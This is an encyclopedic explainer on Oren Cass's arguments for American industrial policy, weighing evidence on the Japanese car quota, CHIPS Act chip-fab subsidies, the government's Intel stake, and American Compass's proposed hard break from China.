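# Oren Cass on industrial policy, semiconductors and technology competition with China

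## What is Oren Cass's case for industrial policy?

Oren Cass is an American policy writer and the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank in Washington. He is one of the American right's best-known advocates of industrial policy, meaning government action to raise investment in chosen industries through subsidies, loans, tariffs, purchasing rules or other tools. Republican leaders since the 1980s have mostly preferred free trade and tax cuts. Cass thinks a country's ability to make things matters too much to leave to private investors alone, and his favourite example is computer chips.

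Cass came to the subject as domestic policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. In Bateman and Cass's *Oren Cass* (2026), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he recalled writing a standard Republican briefing on trade and Romney asking in reply what they were going to do about China. Cass found economists' answers thin. In 2014 the conservative magazine National Review ran his cover story "Fight the Dragon", which called for retaliation against Chinese trade practices. Cass said ten years later that the editors had decided to publish a rebuttal even before they printed his story. In the rebuttal, Michael Strain and Ramesh Ponnuru argued that free trade almost always benefits the country that adopts it, whatever other countries do. Cass founded American Compass in 2020 and launched it that May with a collection of essays called "Rebooting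 the American System", named after the American System, a nineteenth-century programme of tariffs and federal investment. In a blurb for American Compass' *The New Conservatives*, a 2025 anthology that Cass edited, Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, says he looks to the group for advice.

Chips come up throughout Cass's argument, and making them involves companies in several countries. Engineers first design a chip, laying out billions of tiny switches called transistors. American firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm lead this stage, but those three own no factories to make their chips. A factory called a fab then builds up the design in layers on discs of silicon. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The machines inside the fabs come mostly from American, Japanese and Dutch firms, and ASML,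 a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the tools that print the finest patterns. The United States is therefore strong in design and equipment but depends on Taiwan for much of the fabrication.

### Why the market is not enough

Cass (2019) made his case most concisely in a July 2019 debate speech, *America Should Adopt an Industrial Policy*. He argued that markets do not automatically allocate resources well across industries, that policymakers have tools that can help, and that the flawed policies real politics produces can still improve on the status quo.

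Cass's case rests mostly on the first claim. Investors put money where they expect the highest return. This serves the public when the most profitable activity is also socially valuable, but nothing in economics guarantees that it will be. An investor choosing between a factory and a software company has no reason to count the suppliers the factory would sustain, the engineers it would train or its use in a war. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and they call it a market failure when prices leave them out. Cass accepts the term "market failure" but finds it narrow. In a 2020 debate with Scott Lincicome, a trade specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, he argued that markets were never meant to judge which investments will benefit a nation over the long term. He contrasts his view with a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, an adviser to the first President Bush: "Computer chips,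 potato chips, what's the difference?"

If another country's government subsidises factories, building there becomes the profitable choice for American firms too, so where industries locate depends more on policy than on natural strengths. This view puts Cass at odds with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that countries gain by specialising in what they can produce at the lowest relative cost and trading for the rest.

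David Ricardo's 1817 example shows the logic. England needs the yearly labour of 100 men to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If Portugal makes only wine and trades it for English cloth one for one, it gets for 80 men's labour cloth that would have taken 90. England gets for 100 men's labour wine that would have taken 120. Both countries gain, even though Portugal can make both goods with less labour.

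Cass has three objections to using comparative advantage as a guide to policy. First, he argued in *Comparative Disadvantage*, a January 2020 essay for American Compass, that countries create their advantages. Israel, founded by refugees and repeatedly at war, became a technology power largely because its government set out to make it one. Second, he argued in *Free Trade's Origin Myth* (Law & Liberty, 2024) that it matters which products a country makes. If the wine in Ricardo's example of trading wine for cloth were advanced semiconductors, it would be hard to see what a country gained by giving them up for weaving. Third, he expects other governments to pursue the valuable industries, leaving a country that relies on free trade to specialise in whatever remains.

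The last complaint is about how the United States pays for its imports. In Ricardo's model, countries trade goods for goods, and he thought the result depended on capital's reluctance to move abroad. The United States has instead paid for much of its imports with bonds, shares and property, and Cass counts $15 trillion of trade deficits since 1992. Even in advanced technology products, a $60 billion surplus became a deficit of nearly $250 billion over thirty years. This argument supports balancing trade as a whole, but it gives little help in deciding which industries deserve support.

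Free-market economists answered quickly. Donald Boudreaux, writing in 2020 for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), said every competent economist knows that comparative advantage changes and that laws, institutions and personal choices shape it. Textbooks, he said, hold it fixed only to make the logic clear. Phillip Magness, in Law & Liberty, disputed Cass's claim that economists largely ignored Ricardo's theory for a century. He noted that Alfred Marshall, whom Cass had cited as a sceptic, gave a conventional Ricardian account in 1919. This historical criticism does not refute Cass's economic argument. Because Boudreaux accepts that laws and institutions shape comparative advantage, the remaining dispute is whether officials can change it for the better.

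### What factories bring with them

Cass's central economic claim is that innovation follows production. He leans on Andy Grove, who ran Intel in its best years and wrote after retiring that American firms had lost the ability to mass-produce inventions at home because they had sent manufacturing and engineering abroad. Grove warned, "Losing the ability to scale will ultimately damage our capacity to innovate." The reasoning is that engineers and suppliers near the plant learn from getting a prototype to work in volume, and the next product builds on what they learned. In the 2020 debate Cass added research by Ricardo Hausmann of Harvard and César Hidalgo of MIT, who found that what a country makes today helps determine what it can make tomorrow, and that national economies do better with a wide range of capabilities.

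American Compass' *Industry*, an unsigned statement of the group's position, goes further and asserts that attempts to keep research at home while manufacturing leaves "have repeatedly failed". Chip design doesn't fit this claim well, since Nvidia became the leading designer of AI chips while TSMC made them in Taiwan. Grove's warning fits fabrication much better, since Intel lost its lead and the know-how for making the most advanced chips became concentrated around TSMC. The claim looks sound for manufacturing knowledge but too strong as a rule about all research.

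Defence is the simplest part of the case, and Cass has said he almost feels bad raising something so obvious. A country that can assemble a fighter jet still needs semiconductors, steel and aeronautical engineers, and market prices give companies no reason to maintain them in peacetime. Cass therefore called industrial policy "essential for national security" in his Foreign Affairs article *How Trump Can Rebuild America*.

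Cass's argument about work and place begins with the example of a barber. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so a barber's pay rises only if his customers' pay does, and someone in town must work in a trade where output per worker grows. Cass says manufacturing, in which he includes farming, mining and energy, provides that growth and pays unusually well for men without much education. It also gives a town something to sell. He argues that when the factory closes, communities end up "exporting need": their income arrives as disability payments and other transfers, and the therapist who treats disabled residents becomes in effect the local exporter.

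Lincicome disputed Cass's facts. He said manufacturing's share of the economy has shrunk across the rich world because people buy more services as they get richer, and that goods fell from about half of American household budgets in the 1960s to a third by 2010. He also said Japan and Germany had lost a larger share of their factory jobs than the United States, although Cass had just named both as countries spared such losses. He added that American factories remain among the most productive in the world. Cass's complaint is that their productivity has fallen, since he says they needed more labour in 2022 than in 2012 for the same output. Lincicome's figures weaken the case for industrial policy as a cure for lost factory jobs, but they don't affect the defence argument, which depends on which goods a country can make and hardly at all on how many people make them.

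### The tools

Cass's 2019 list of industrial policies included vocational education, faster permits, public funding of basic research, a tax on foreign purchases of American assets, and local content rules. A year later he said the government should not act as a venture capitalist. He preferred research consortia in which companies put up their own money first and the government matches it, because companies' willingness to invest is a test of whether the idea is any good.

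American Compass gathered a wider set of proposals in "Moving the Chains", a 2020 collection of nine strategies by nine authors from the left and right. Cass wrote the one on regulation, which would let new plants follow the same environmental rules as existing ones. Michael Lind of the University of Texas proposed local content rules, and Terrence Keeley of the investment firm BlackRock proposed a national development bank. American Compass later turned both of these proposals into policy briefs.

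The American Compass brief on local content proposes that the Commerce and Defense departments list goods critical to security or industry. At least half the value of any listed good sold in the United States would have to come from domestic labour and parts. Companies would decide how to comply. The rule would guarantee a market for domestic production, and competition within that market would determine which companies succeed.

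The other half of Cass's case is financing for construction. In a Financial Times column written after the first wave of Biden-era subsidies, including the CHIPS Act for semiconductors, he noted that spending on factory construction had nearly tripled between mid-2021 and mid-2023. He took this as proof that companies respond to industrial policy, but said the Biden framework was too tentative to go further and called for an "industrial finance authority" with a long-term commitment. The think tank American Compass has outlined a development bank that suggests how such a body could work. According to its brief, the bank would borrow cheaply, guarantee loans and help finance large projects alongside private investors. The government would back it with $100 billion of callable capital, which it would pay only if the bank could not meet its debts. The brief estimates that this could draw in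 $1.5 trillion of private funds and that the public cost would "most likely" be zero.

That estimate is optimistic. The $1.5 trillion matches the 15-to-1 ratio of private to public money that the brief credits to the European Investment Bank, but the American bank is only a proposal. American Compass' *National Development Bank* also describes the intended projects as riskier and lower-yielding than private lenders will accept. Guaranteeing such loans benefits the borrower and exposes taxpayers to risk, even in years without defaults. American Compass has since proposed, in *Federal Loan Guarantees for Industrial Equipment Finance* (2026), that the federal government guarantee part of the collateral or resale value behind loans and leases for factory machinery.

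Cass said in the Bateman and Cass interview that tariffs favour domestic suppliers, which encourages foreign producers to build in the United States, and give Washington something to bargain with. He wants trade in which a country's total exports and imports roughly match. In his view, a deficit with one partner does not prove unfair practices, but those who say a massive one is harmless bear the burden of proof.

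### The Japanese car quota

The precedent his side describes in most detail is a limit on car imports under Ronald Reagan. By 1980 Japanese makers held 21% of the American market and Detroit was losing billions. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* recounts that Congress was ready to legislate a quota, but the administration instead pressed Japan to limit its own exports. From 1981 Japan capped them at 1.68 million cars a year. The cap did not cover cars that Japanese companies built in the United States.

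Writing for American Compass in 2022, Wells King and Dan Vaughn Jr. estimated that the quota raised prices by 8% on average and cost buyers $5.1 billion. They also credited it with generating, within a decade, more than $25 billion of foreign investment in 2022 dollars, eight assembly plants and over 100,000 jobs, many of them in the South. The Japanese firms began by assembling cars in America, then moved parts production and design there too. Cass made the same causal claim in the 2020 debate.

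Economists have estimated a higher cost. In the Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History* (2022), Lincicome cited work by Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin that put it at up to $6 billion in 1984 alone, because American and European cars also became more expensive. Much of the money went abroad, since a quota lets the foreign seller charge more for each scarce car, whereas a tariff would have raised revenue for the Treasury. Jaime de Melo and David Tarr calculated that ending the quota in 1984 would have brought a gain of $10 billion, including $8 billion that was going to Japanese producers.

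The timing counts against the claim that the quota on Japanese cars rescued Detroit. In a 2025 review of the evidence, Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, cites a study by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes. They found that the quota began raising Japanese car prices only in 1984 and 1985, and that the effect was not statistically significant until 1986. The recession had ended in 1982, and Detroit made record profits in 1984. During the crisis years, the quota hardly restrained Japanese carmakers because so few people were buying cars.

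Whether the quota brought Japanese car factories to America is a closer question. Honda executives said in 1977 that they intended to expand their Ohio motorcycle plant to make cars, and Nissan's board had been considering an American plant for a decade before the oil shock of 1979. Finished cars are costly to ship, so makers tend to build near their customers once a model sells well, and Korean and European firms later did so without facing a quota. Ozimek concludes that the quota at most slightly sped up the Japanese companies' plans, while Lincicome concedes that it accelerated some investment in the mid-1980s. The early plans do not quite settle the question, because a company can respond to a threatened quota before it exists, and Ozimek himself lists protection against future trade barriers among the reasons to build locally. The evidence supports crediting the quota with bringing some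 plants forward at a high price, but not with creating an entire industry.

### Three objections and his answers

Boudreaux's main argument against Cass was that officials who override market prices are guessing, because prices gather scattered and constantly changing information about costs, skills and wants from millions of people, and no ministry can collect it. Cass replies that markets don't account for the long-run national benefits he cares about, and that Germany, Japan and China have supported manufacturing without ruining it. These examples show that intervention can coexist with success, but not how those countries would have done without it. The design of some of his tools gives him a better defence. To set a content rule or a quota, officials need to know which goods matter, but they can leave companies to work out how to make them. A development bank requires much more knowledge,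 because someone has to choose the projects.

Political capture is a harder objection for Cass to answer. Once the state hands out favours, companies will lobby for them and politicians will reward friends. Cass granted in 2019 that opportunities for this "will abound". He answered that the present arrangement is also a mess, built on a mistaken view of the economy, and that an imperfect policy with the right aim would still improve on it. American Compass' local content brief adds that special interests already have an outsized say in trade agreements, but that is no reason to expect the new favours to be smaller. Recent practice is discouraging. *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker with ties to Donald Trump Jr. It also reports that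 a Senate committee rejected a ban on federal stakes in businesses connected to the president's family. Cass did not design those deals, and government shareholding is hard to reconcile with his 2020 warning against public venture capital. But the deals show how an administration he has often supported carried out an active industrial policy.

Consumers also pay more. When Bateman asked in February 2026 whether breaking dependence on China required economic pain, Cass said yes. He blamed those who had created the dependence, and said the pain so far had been much milder than economists predicted. He argued that investment means accepting a short-term cost for a long-term gain. The comparison is fair, but investments can fail, and a household that pays more for a car this year has no claim on the factory's later earnings. Cass does not promise quick relief, since he thinks the damage took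 thirty or forty years to build up. But he said early progress should be visible within the first year or two, with domestic investment rising and companies building factories in America that they would once have put overseas.

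## Why did he back subsidies for American chip factories, and what have they achieved?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, or CHIPS Act, was Washington's first large trial of the kind of policy Cass wanted. It pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, so that the country depends less on Taiwan and South Korea for advanced chips. It offers $39 billion in manufacturing grants, $13 billion for research and a tax credit on the cost of new plants. Congress had authorised the programme in its defence bill for 2021, after the Senate backed it by 96 votes to 4, but took another year and a half to fund it. Cass and American Compass argued for the money during that time.

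### The diagnosis

American Compass laid out the problem in *A Guide to the Semiconductor Industry* (2021), which reported that the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen by two-thirds since 1990 and that the country had dropped from first place to fifth. *Winning the Chip Race* (2025), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, similarly puts the share at 37% in 1990 and 10% in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), a Commerce Department survey of the industry, puts it at 12%. The share fell because Asian capacity grew much faster than American capacity, which did not shrink over those decades.

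American Compass said an advanced fab cost 30–60% more to build in the United States, and that foreign subsidies explained "the vast majority" of the difference. The chart behind this figure compares the total cost of owning a fab for ten years, not just the cost of construction. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that manufacturing costs 30–45% more in the United States, and SIA says building and operating a fab costs 25–50% more. Cass later wrote that a plant was about 30% cheaper to build in Taiwan or South Korea. That means it costs about 43% more to build in the United States, which is within all three ranges.

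The cost gap is well supported, but subsidies probably explain less of it than American Compass said. SIA's range comes from a 2020 study with Boston Consulting Group, which attributed 40–70% of the gap to government incentives. Labour, construction and other running costs made up the rest. Companies in the Commerce Department survey ranked labour cost and availability as the two most important factors in deciding where to invest, and rated the United States weak on both. If Asian fabs are also cheaper to build and staff, American subsidies would have to continue even after Asian governments stopped theirs.

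The guide also criticized Intel, which got stuck on one generation of chips in the 2010s while TSMC moved ahead. TSMC began to invest more than Intel in the middle of that decade, yet Intel consistently spent more on dividends and share buybacks, so it did not fall behind for lack of money. Ben Thompson offers another explanation in *U.S. Intel*, a 2025 essay in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He argues that Intel missed the smartphone market, so TSMC got the huge orders that pay for each new generation of fabs. Foreign subsidies explain why new factories went to Asia better than they explain why Intel lost its technical lead.

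### How a grant and a tax credit close the gap

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a fab costs $20 billion to build and run for ten years in Taiwan and 40% more, or $28 billion, in Arizona. A company that can sell the same chips from either site will choose Taiwan unless something offsets the $8 billion difference. Suppose also that $16 billion of the Arizona cost goes on buildings and machines, which qualify for the tax credit. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% for plants and equipment that enter service after that year. The fab might also get a grant of about 10%, based on the $6.6 billion TSMC was granted towards a planned $65 billion.

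| Billions of dollars | With the original 25% credit | With the 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of building in Arizona | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tax credit on $16 billion | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Grant of 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gap that remains | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Customers who want a supplier outside Taiwan might pay enough extra to cover $0.8 billion, but with a 60% cost gap, the same support would leave $4.8 billion uncovered. The grant and credit pay only for construction, while higher running costs continue after the tenth year. The Commerce Department survey recommended permanent incentives, partly because steady construction would lower costs by keeping skilled workers and suppliers in place. The 2025 tax law instead kept the requirement that projects begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

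### "Pass the CHIPS, Please"

In July 2022, as the Senate neared a vote on the subsidies, the Wall Street Journal's editorial page opposed them. Cass (2022) answered the editorial point by point in *Pass the CHIPS, Please*.

The Journal complained that taxpayers would subsidise "highly profitable companies that don't need the help". Cass replied that the editors had confused profits with incentives. A profitable chipmaker still builds its next fab where it will earn the most, so a subsidy can change the location. He noted that the Journal had used the same reasoning to support the 2017 corporate tax cuts, which also went to profitable companies. Cass has the better argument, but it leaves open how much Congress should pay, and a company with several governments bidding for its fab has good reason to exaggerate what it needs.

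He was also right to reject the Journal's claim that fabrication had moved to Asia because many chips are low-margin commodities, since Taiwan leads in the most advanced chips. But he attributed the move entirely to decades of Asian industrial policy, which leaves out differences in labour and construction costs.

Cass's more important argument concerned plants that companies had already announced. The Journal counted $80 billion of new American investment through 2025 and saw no need for a subsidy. Cass said much of that investment depended on the bill. Intel had warned that its $20 billion Ohio project did, and a $5 billion GlobalWafers plant in Texas did too. He quoted a Taiwanese official who said TSMC had started building in Arizona "basically because of trust" that Congress would pass the bill. This is plausible, but the companies giving the warnings all stood to receive money. Their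 statements show that they wanted the subsidy and might have delayed without it, but don't prove that they would never have built.

Cass and the Journal disagreed about the history of Sematech, a research consortium that American chipmakers and the federal government funded together from the late 1980s, when Japanese firms were taking the market. The Journal relied on T.J. Rodgers, a former chip executive, who said the consortium "did zero for the industry" and cited layoffs there in 2002 as a sign that it was obsolete. Cass pointed out that those layoffs came about fifteen years after it opened, during a slump in which Intel also cut thousands of jobs. He cited a National Academy of Sciences report finding that most of the industry credited Sematech with "some role" in its recovery in the 1990s. After federal subsidies ended in 1996, member companies increased their contributions.

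That evidence refutes the claim that Sematech did nothing. But "some role" is modest praise, and the Reagan administration was also putting trade pressure on Japan at the time, so the consortium's own contribution is hard to isolate. Because Sematech paid for shared research, its record supports the CHIPS Act's research funding more directly than the much larger sum for factories.

### Conditions on the money

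Republicans in Congress objected less to the spending than to what its recipients might do in China. The CHIPS Act's guardrails limit investment in China by firms that take its money. Intel and others lobbied to loosen them, and a large group of House conservatives titled a memo "Chips for China".

Cass wanted strict limits on investment in China but thought the subsidy bill was the wrong place for them. Every condition on a grant makes it less valuable and so weakens the reason to build in the United States. In a 2022 Financial Times column, which American Compass republished, he pointed out the perverse result that a chipmaker that built at home with public support would face limits in China, while one that refused to invest at home could work freely with the Chinese government. He wanted Congress to bind all firms instead. After the Senate passed the bill, he said in a statement from American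 Compass (2022) that restrictions on American firms' business in China should be a central focus of the next Congress.

Cass's logic is sound on incentives but weaker on one point. Conservatives worried that a grant for an Ohio fab would free Intel's own cash for a Chinese one. Cass replied that money is not fungible here because the company must build the American plant to get paid. But if it would have built the plant anyway, the grant does free up cash, and guardrails are then the only protection until Congress passes a general rule.

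The Biden administration added conditions of its own, such as asking companies seeking large grants to provide childcare for their workers, including construction workers. Reason's *Oren Cass Notices One of Industrial Policy's Fatal Flaws* reports that Cass called this "extraordinarily disappointing" at a conference. He said bipartisan support for industrial policy required each party to put aside social goals that the other did not share, and that any company that needed childcare to attract workers could offer it without being told to. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the policy as practical, saying that a new fab needed 7,000 to 9,000 workers, almost no one in the building trades was unemployed, and companies would have to recruit women.

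Reason replied that Cass was now trusting the market to provide childcare, though he had not trusted it to provide chip factories. The comparison is a little unfair, since a factory's owner gets most of the benefit of a childcare programme but only part of the benefit of a secure national chip supply. Reason's point about politics is harder to answer, because elected officials will always want to attach their own goals to large sums of money. Chris Griswold, policy director at American Compass, conceded much the same in "Chipping Away", his 2024 review of the law. He could easily imagine Republicans adding conservative conditions to a future programme, and proposed that Congress limit requirements to those directly necessary for a law's stated purpose.

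Griswold also thought fellow conservatives exaggerated the harm from the childcare and diversity rules. By mid-2024 the Commerce Department had committed most of the grant money. Griswold worried more about environmental reviews, which Raimondo had warned could take years, and about a shortage of skilled workers. He suggested addressing the shortage with more on-the-job training and, in the meantime, temporary visas for foreign workers.

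### What companies have built

The most ambitious claim in "Chipping Away" is that the CHIPS Act did more for investment than the 2017 tax cuts. Griswold pointed to TSMC, which raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022 and $65 billion in 2024, as federal support became firmer. Spread over ten years, the $65 billion comes to $6.5 billion a year, about as much as foreign companies spent annually, on average, on new or expanded businesses across the whole American economy in the two years after the tax cuts. He also cited an estimate by Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, that construction spending on computer and electronics factories had risen 15-fold.

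The comparison is skewed in favor of the CHIPS Act because it sets one company's plans against money that other companies had spent. It also leaves out American firms, whose investment the tax cuts were mainly supposed to raise. The construction figures are better evidence because they count work under way. Griswold himself said the fair test would be the state of the industry at the end of the decade.

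By 2026 the main projects had made uneven progress. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024, and Semafor's *The US needs a chips game changer. Intel isn't that* reported that the Arizona business made its first profit, more than $150 million, in the first half of 2025. TSMC had by then raised its planned investment to $165 billion, though it still introduces its newest technology in Taiwan. Intel opened an advanced fab in Arizona in 2025, but its Ohio project has been delayed. In early 2024 Intel blamed slow federal payments, and a year later it postponed the first Ohio fab's opening to 2030 or 2031.

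Samsung slowed work on its Texas plant when it lacked customers, then won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla in July 2025 to make chips there. Micron, which makes memory chips, broke ground in New York in January 2026 and plans to start production at its new Idaho fab in 2027. The Ohio and Texas cases show that a construction subsidy can make a fab cheaper to build but doesn't guarantee orders for its chips.

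The Semiconductor Industry Association expects American chipmaking capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032, with more than $450 billion of private investment. Because other countries are building too, its 2024 forecast with Boston Consulting Group projected that the American share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. It also projected that the American share of capacity for the most advanced processors would rise from zero to 28% by 2032. If that happens, the CHIPS Act will have done much more to secure the supply of advanced chips than to raise America's overall share.

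### How much would they have built anyway?

Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they already planned more than $200 billion of capital spending in the United States from 2023 to 2032, and that they expected governments to provide 19% of it on average. The difference between that $200 billion and SIA's $450 billion is not a reliable measure of what the CHIPS Act added. The companies were already counting on some public money, so their total doesn't show what they would have built without it. SIA's total also includes investment that the AI boom would have encouraged anyway.

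The public cost of the subsidies depends heavily on how much companies would have built without them. A 25% credit and a 10% grant together cost the public 35 cents for each dollar of investment. If companies would have built half of it anyway, the public pays 70 cents for each additional dollar, or 90 cents with the 35% credit. Both figures are twice the headline rate, though that may still be worth paying to insure against a war over Taiwan.

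TSMC's history gives evidence for both sides. It announced its Arizona plant two years before Congress funded the law, though it expected support. It made its largest increase, an extra $100 billion in March 2025, without a new grant, while demand for AI chips was soaring and President Trump was threatening tariffs. The subsidies probably brought some plants forward and drew others to the United States, while demand and trade policy probably account for a good part of the later growth.

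American Compass had already argued for adding tariffs. In "Chipping Away" Griswold accepted that countries competing to subsidise fabs could waste money and build too many of them. He quoted Michael Lind's argument that subsidies let companies play governments off against each other, whereas tariffs and local content rules make companies build in the market where they want to sell. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips that would exempt companies building in the United States. The tariff he signed in January 2026 was much narrower. It charged 25% on certain advanced AI chips and exempted many American uses. A broad tariff would raise costs for the American companies that buy chips, including those building data centres, long before new fabs could replace the imports.

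### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms of the largest American award, which had gone to Intel. It took a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion, on top of $2.2 billion in grants already paid, and became the largest shareholder, according to S&P Global. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the deal as in effect a conversion of Intel's CHIPS Act grant into shares. Part of the money came from a separate defence programme. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with management on most matters.

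Taxpayers gained shares in exchange for money that Intel would otherwise have received as grants. But Intel had been due to receive those grants as it met construction targets, and the new deal dropped most of those conditions. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, a criticism from the left, objects that Intel gets unconditional capital while taxpayers take on risk and gain no control. The change also removed the basis of Cass's 2022 case for the subsidies, which was that a company earns them only by building.

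Cass wrote about the stake in his newsletter and discussed the company on *NVIDIA and Intel*, a September 2025 podcast episode. The episode's description mentions his strong support for the CHIPS Act but does not include his opinion of the stake. In 2024, American Compass had proposed letting a national development bank take shares in companies, but under a permanent body that Congress would create.

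Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute opposed the deal from the start. He warned that Intel would make decisions for political reasons, that officials would press other companies to buy from it, and that private investors would follow political favour. Thompson accepted all of these objections in his Stratechery essay but still called the stake "the least bad option". He argued that Intel could not afford its next generation of fabs without a large outside customer, but no customer would design chips for Intel's factories if Intel might soon give up manufacturing. He thought only a government shareholding could credibly assure customers that Intel would continue. He added that no start-up could replace Intel, and that if Intel quit, the United States would depend entirely on TSMC and Samsung, whose home factories are within reach of Chinese missiles.

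The deal lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. That makes leaving manufacturing more costly for Intel, but the government, as a passive shareholder, cannot order it to keep its fabs. Thompson conceded that there was "a very good chance this won't work".

A year later, the two sides could still interpret the results differently. Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the deal, and in July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It's Working* (2026). Lincicome (2026) replied in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the shares had since dropped almost 40% and that the manufacturing business was still losing money. He also described reported White House pressure on Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to work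 with Intel. Trump announced an Apple deal in June 2026, but it was still unconfirmed in August. Lincicome thinks such pressure distorts the market, whereas Thompson had argued in advance that it was what Intel needed, because a chipmaker improves by filling orders. The share price doesn't show who is right, since investors may be betting on further political help. It would be much stronger evidence if outside customers stayed with Intel because its chips were good.

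The legal basis is also in doubt. Lincicome notes that the CHIPS Act does not expressly authorise the government to own shares. Intel shareholders have sued the company's board and the government over the exchange. Laura Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She argues that the shareholders are doing a job that Congress has neglected. The practice has since spread, and by November 2026 the federal government held stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*.

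## Why does he want a hard break from China?

Subsidies make American factories cheaper to build, but they leave American companies free to do business in China on whatever terms Beijing sets. Cass wants Congress to take away most of that freedom. *A Hard Break from China* (2023), a policy paper from his think tank, American Compass, calls for a law that would forbid investment and technology-sharing between the two countries unless an exception applied. A month later, Cass and his colleague Gabriela Rodriguez made the same case in *Foreign Affairs* (2023).

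### How one economy can steer another

Cass and Rodriguez's case rests mainly on China's economic influence, which they thought would do serious damage even if the country disarmed tomorrow. Cass already held that profit does not always lead investors to what a country needs, and he and Rodriguez added that a state that controls its economy can change which activities are profitable. China can offer a foreign company subsidies and access to 1.4 billion people on condition that the company shares its technology, buys from local suppliers or keeps quiet about human rights. The company's managers then advance the aims of the Chinese Communist Party by doing their jobs.

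The same pressure also affects speech. In 2019 the general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. China cancelled broadcasts of the league's exhibition games there, and the league then cancelled its players' press sessions. American Compass wants to ban the sale of films, sports broadcasts and concerts to China, so that nobody has a financial reason to stay silent. The ban would protect free speech by forbidding Americans to sell their own work there, which is a heavy restriction to impose just to remove a temptation.

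Fox News reported that Qualcomm, BlackRock and Google, which all have ties to China's economy, helped pay for American Compass's fifth-anniversary gala in June 2025. Fox said such links were neither illegal nor unusual in Washington but complicated Cass's image as a champion of separation from China. Cass and American Compass did not respond to Fox's requests for comment.

American Compass wants to protect "economic sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to set the terms of economic activity in its own market. It ranks this above efficiency because a country that always takes the cheapest offer is vulnerable to a rival willing to lose money to gain control. It also admits that nearly every policy it proposes would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The products that most need a new source are those that only China supplies, so they are also the most expensive to replace. And economists'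 usual measures count cheap imports as a gain but give control no value, so by those measures trade with China has been a great success.

The criticism of the measures is fair, but American Compass makes its own cost-benefit claim when it says that staying entangled "will cost far more" than separating, and it estimates neither cost. Without those estimates, an appeal to economic sovereignty can justify any policy, however expensive.

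### Apple and COMAC

Apple shows how the pressure works on a company that has nothing to do with defence. In 2016 China shut down Apple's online book and film stores six months after they opened, and a patent ruling threatened iPhone sales. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to China and signed a pledge to help Chinese manufacturers by buying more Chinese components, working with Chinese universities and investing in Chinese technology companies. According to the news site The Information, whose reporting American Compass relies on, the secret agreement committed Apple to investing $275 billion over five years. Apple already made most of its products in China and would have spent some of that anyway, so the figure overstates what the threats achieved. But Beijing still influenced where one of the world's richest companies put its money, and restricting only a list of military technologies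 would not have prevented that.

COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, used the promise of sales instead. It required foreign suppliers for its first large passenger jet, the C919, to form joint ventures with Chinese firms and hand over advanced technology. General Electric agreed to share its most sophisticated aircraft electronics with Avic, a state-owned company that also builds China's most advanced military aircraft. The C919 made its first commercial flight in May 2023. The deal opened a large market to General Electric, but much of the risk fell on Boeing and the American military.

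The COMAC case is more alarming than Apple's, but it is weaker evidence for a general ban, because a narrow rule on aircraft electronics could have blocked the deal. The jet still depends on engines made by a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. Washington briefly suspended engine sales to COMAC in 2025, and it would lose that leverage after a complete break.

### Banning by default

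The Biden administration's alternative was "de-risking", which restricts a narrow set of sensitive technologies and leaves other trade open. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called it a "small yard and high fence". The main difference is that de-risking allows a deal that no rule mentions, while a hard break blocks it.

| | De-risking | Hard break |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchase of an American company | Legal unless a security review blocks it | Illegal by default |
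| American investment in China | Legal outside listed technologies | Illegal by default, including joint ventures in any country |
| Technology transfer to China | Needs a licence for listed goods or buyers | Faces the kind of controls now used for military technology |
| Trade in ordinary goods | Continues | Continues, with higher tariffs |

American Compass would create a legal class of "Disqualified Foreign Investors", covering companies based in China, anyone under Communist Party control, and Chinese citizens who are not permanent American residents. These investors could not buy American companies, start new ones, join private investment funds or acquire large amounts of property. Americans could not buy shares, debt or land in China. An American company could choose China only if it left the United States.

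American Compass would ban investment in both directions because it thinks ownership works differently in the two systems. Americans who own a factory in China run it for profit and remain subject to the Communist Party, which can seize it. Chinese owners of a factory in America may have to use it for their government's purposes.

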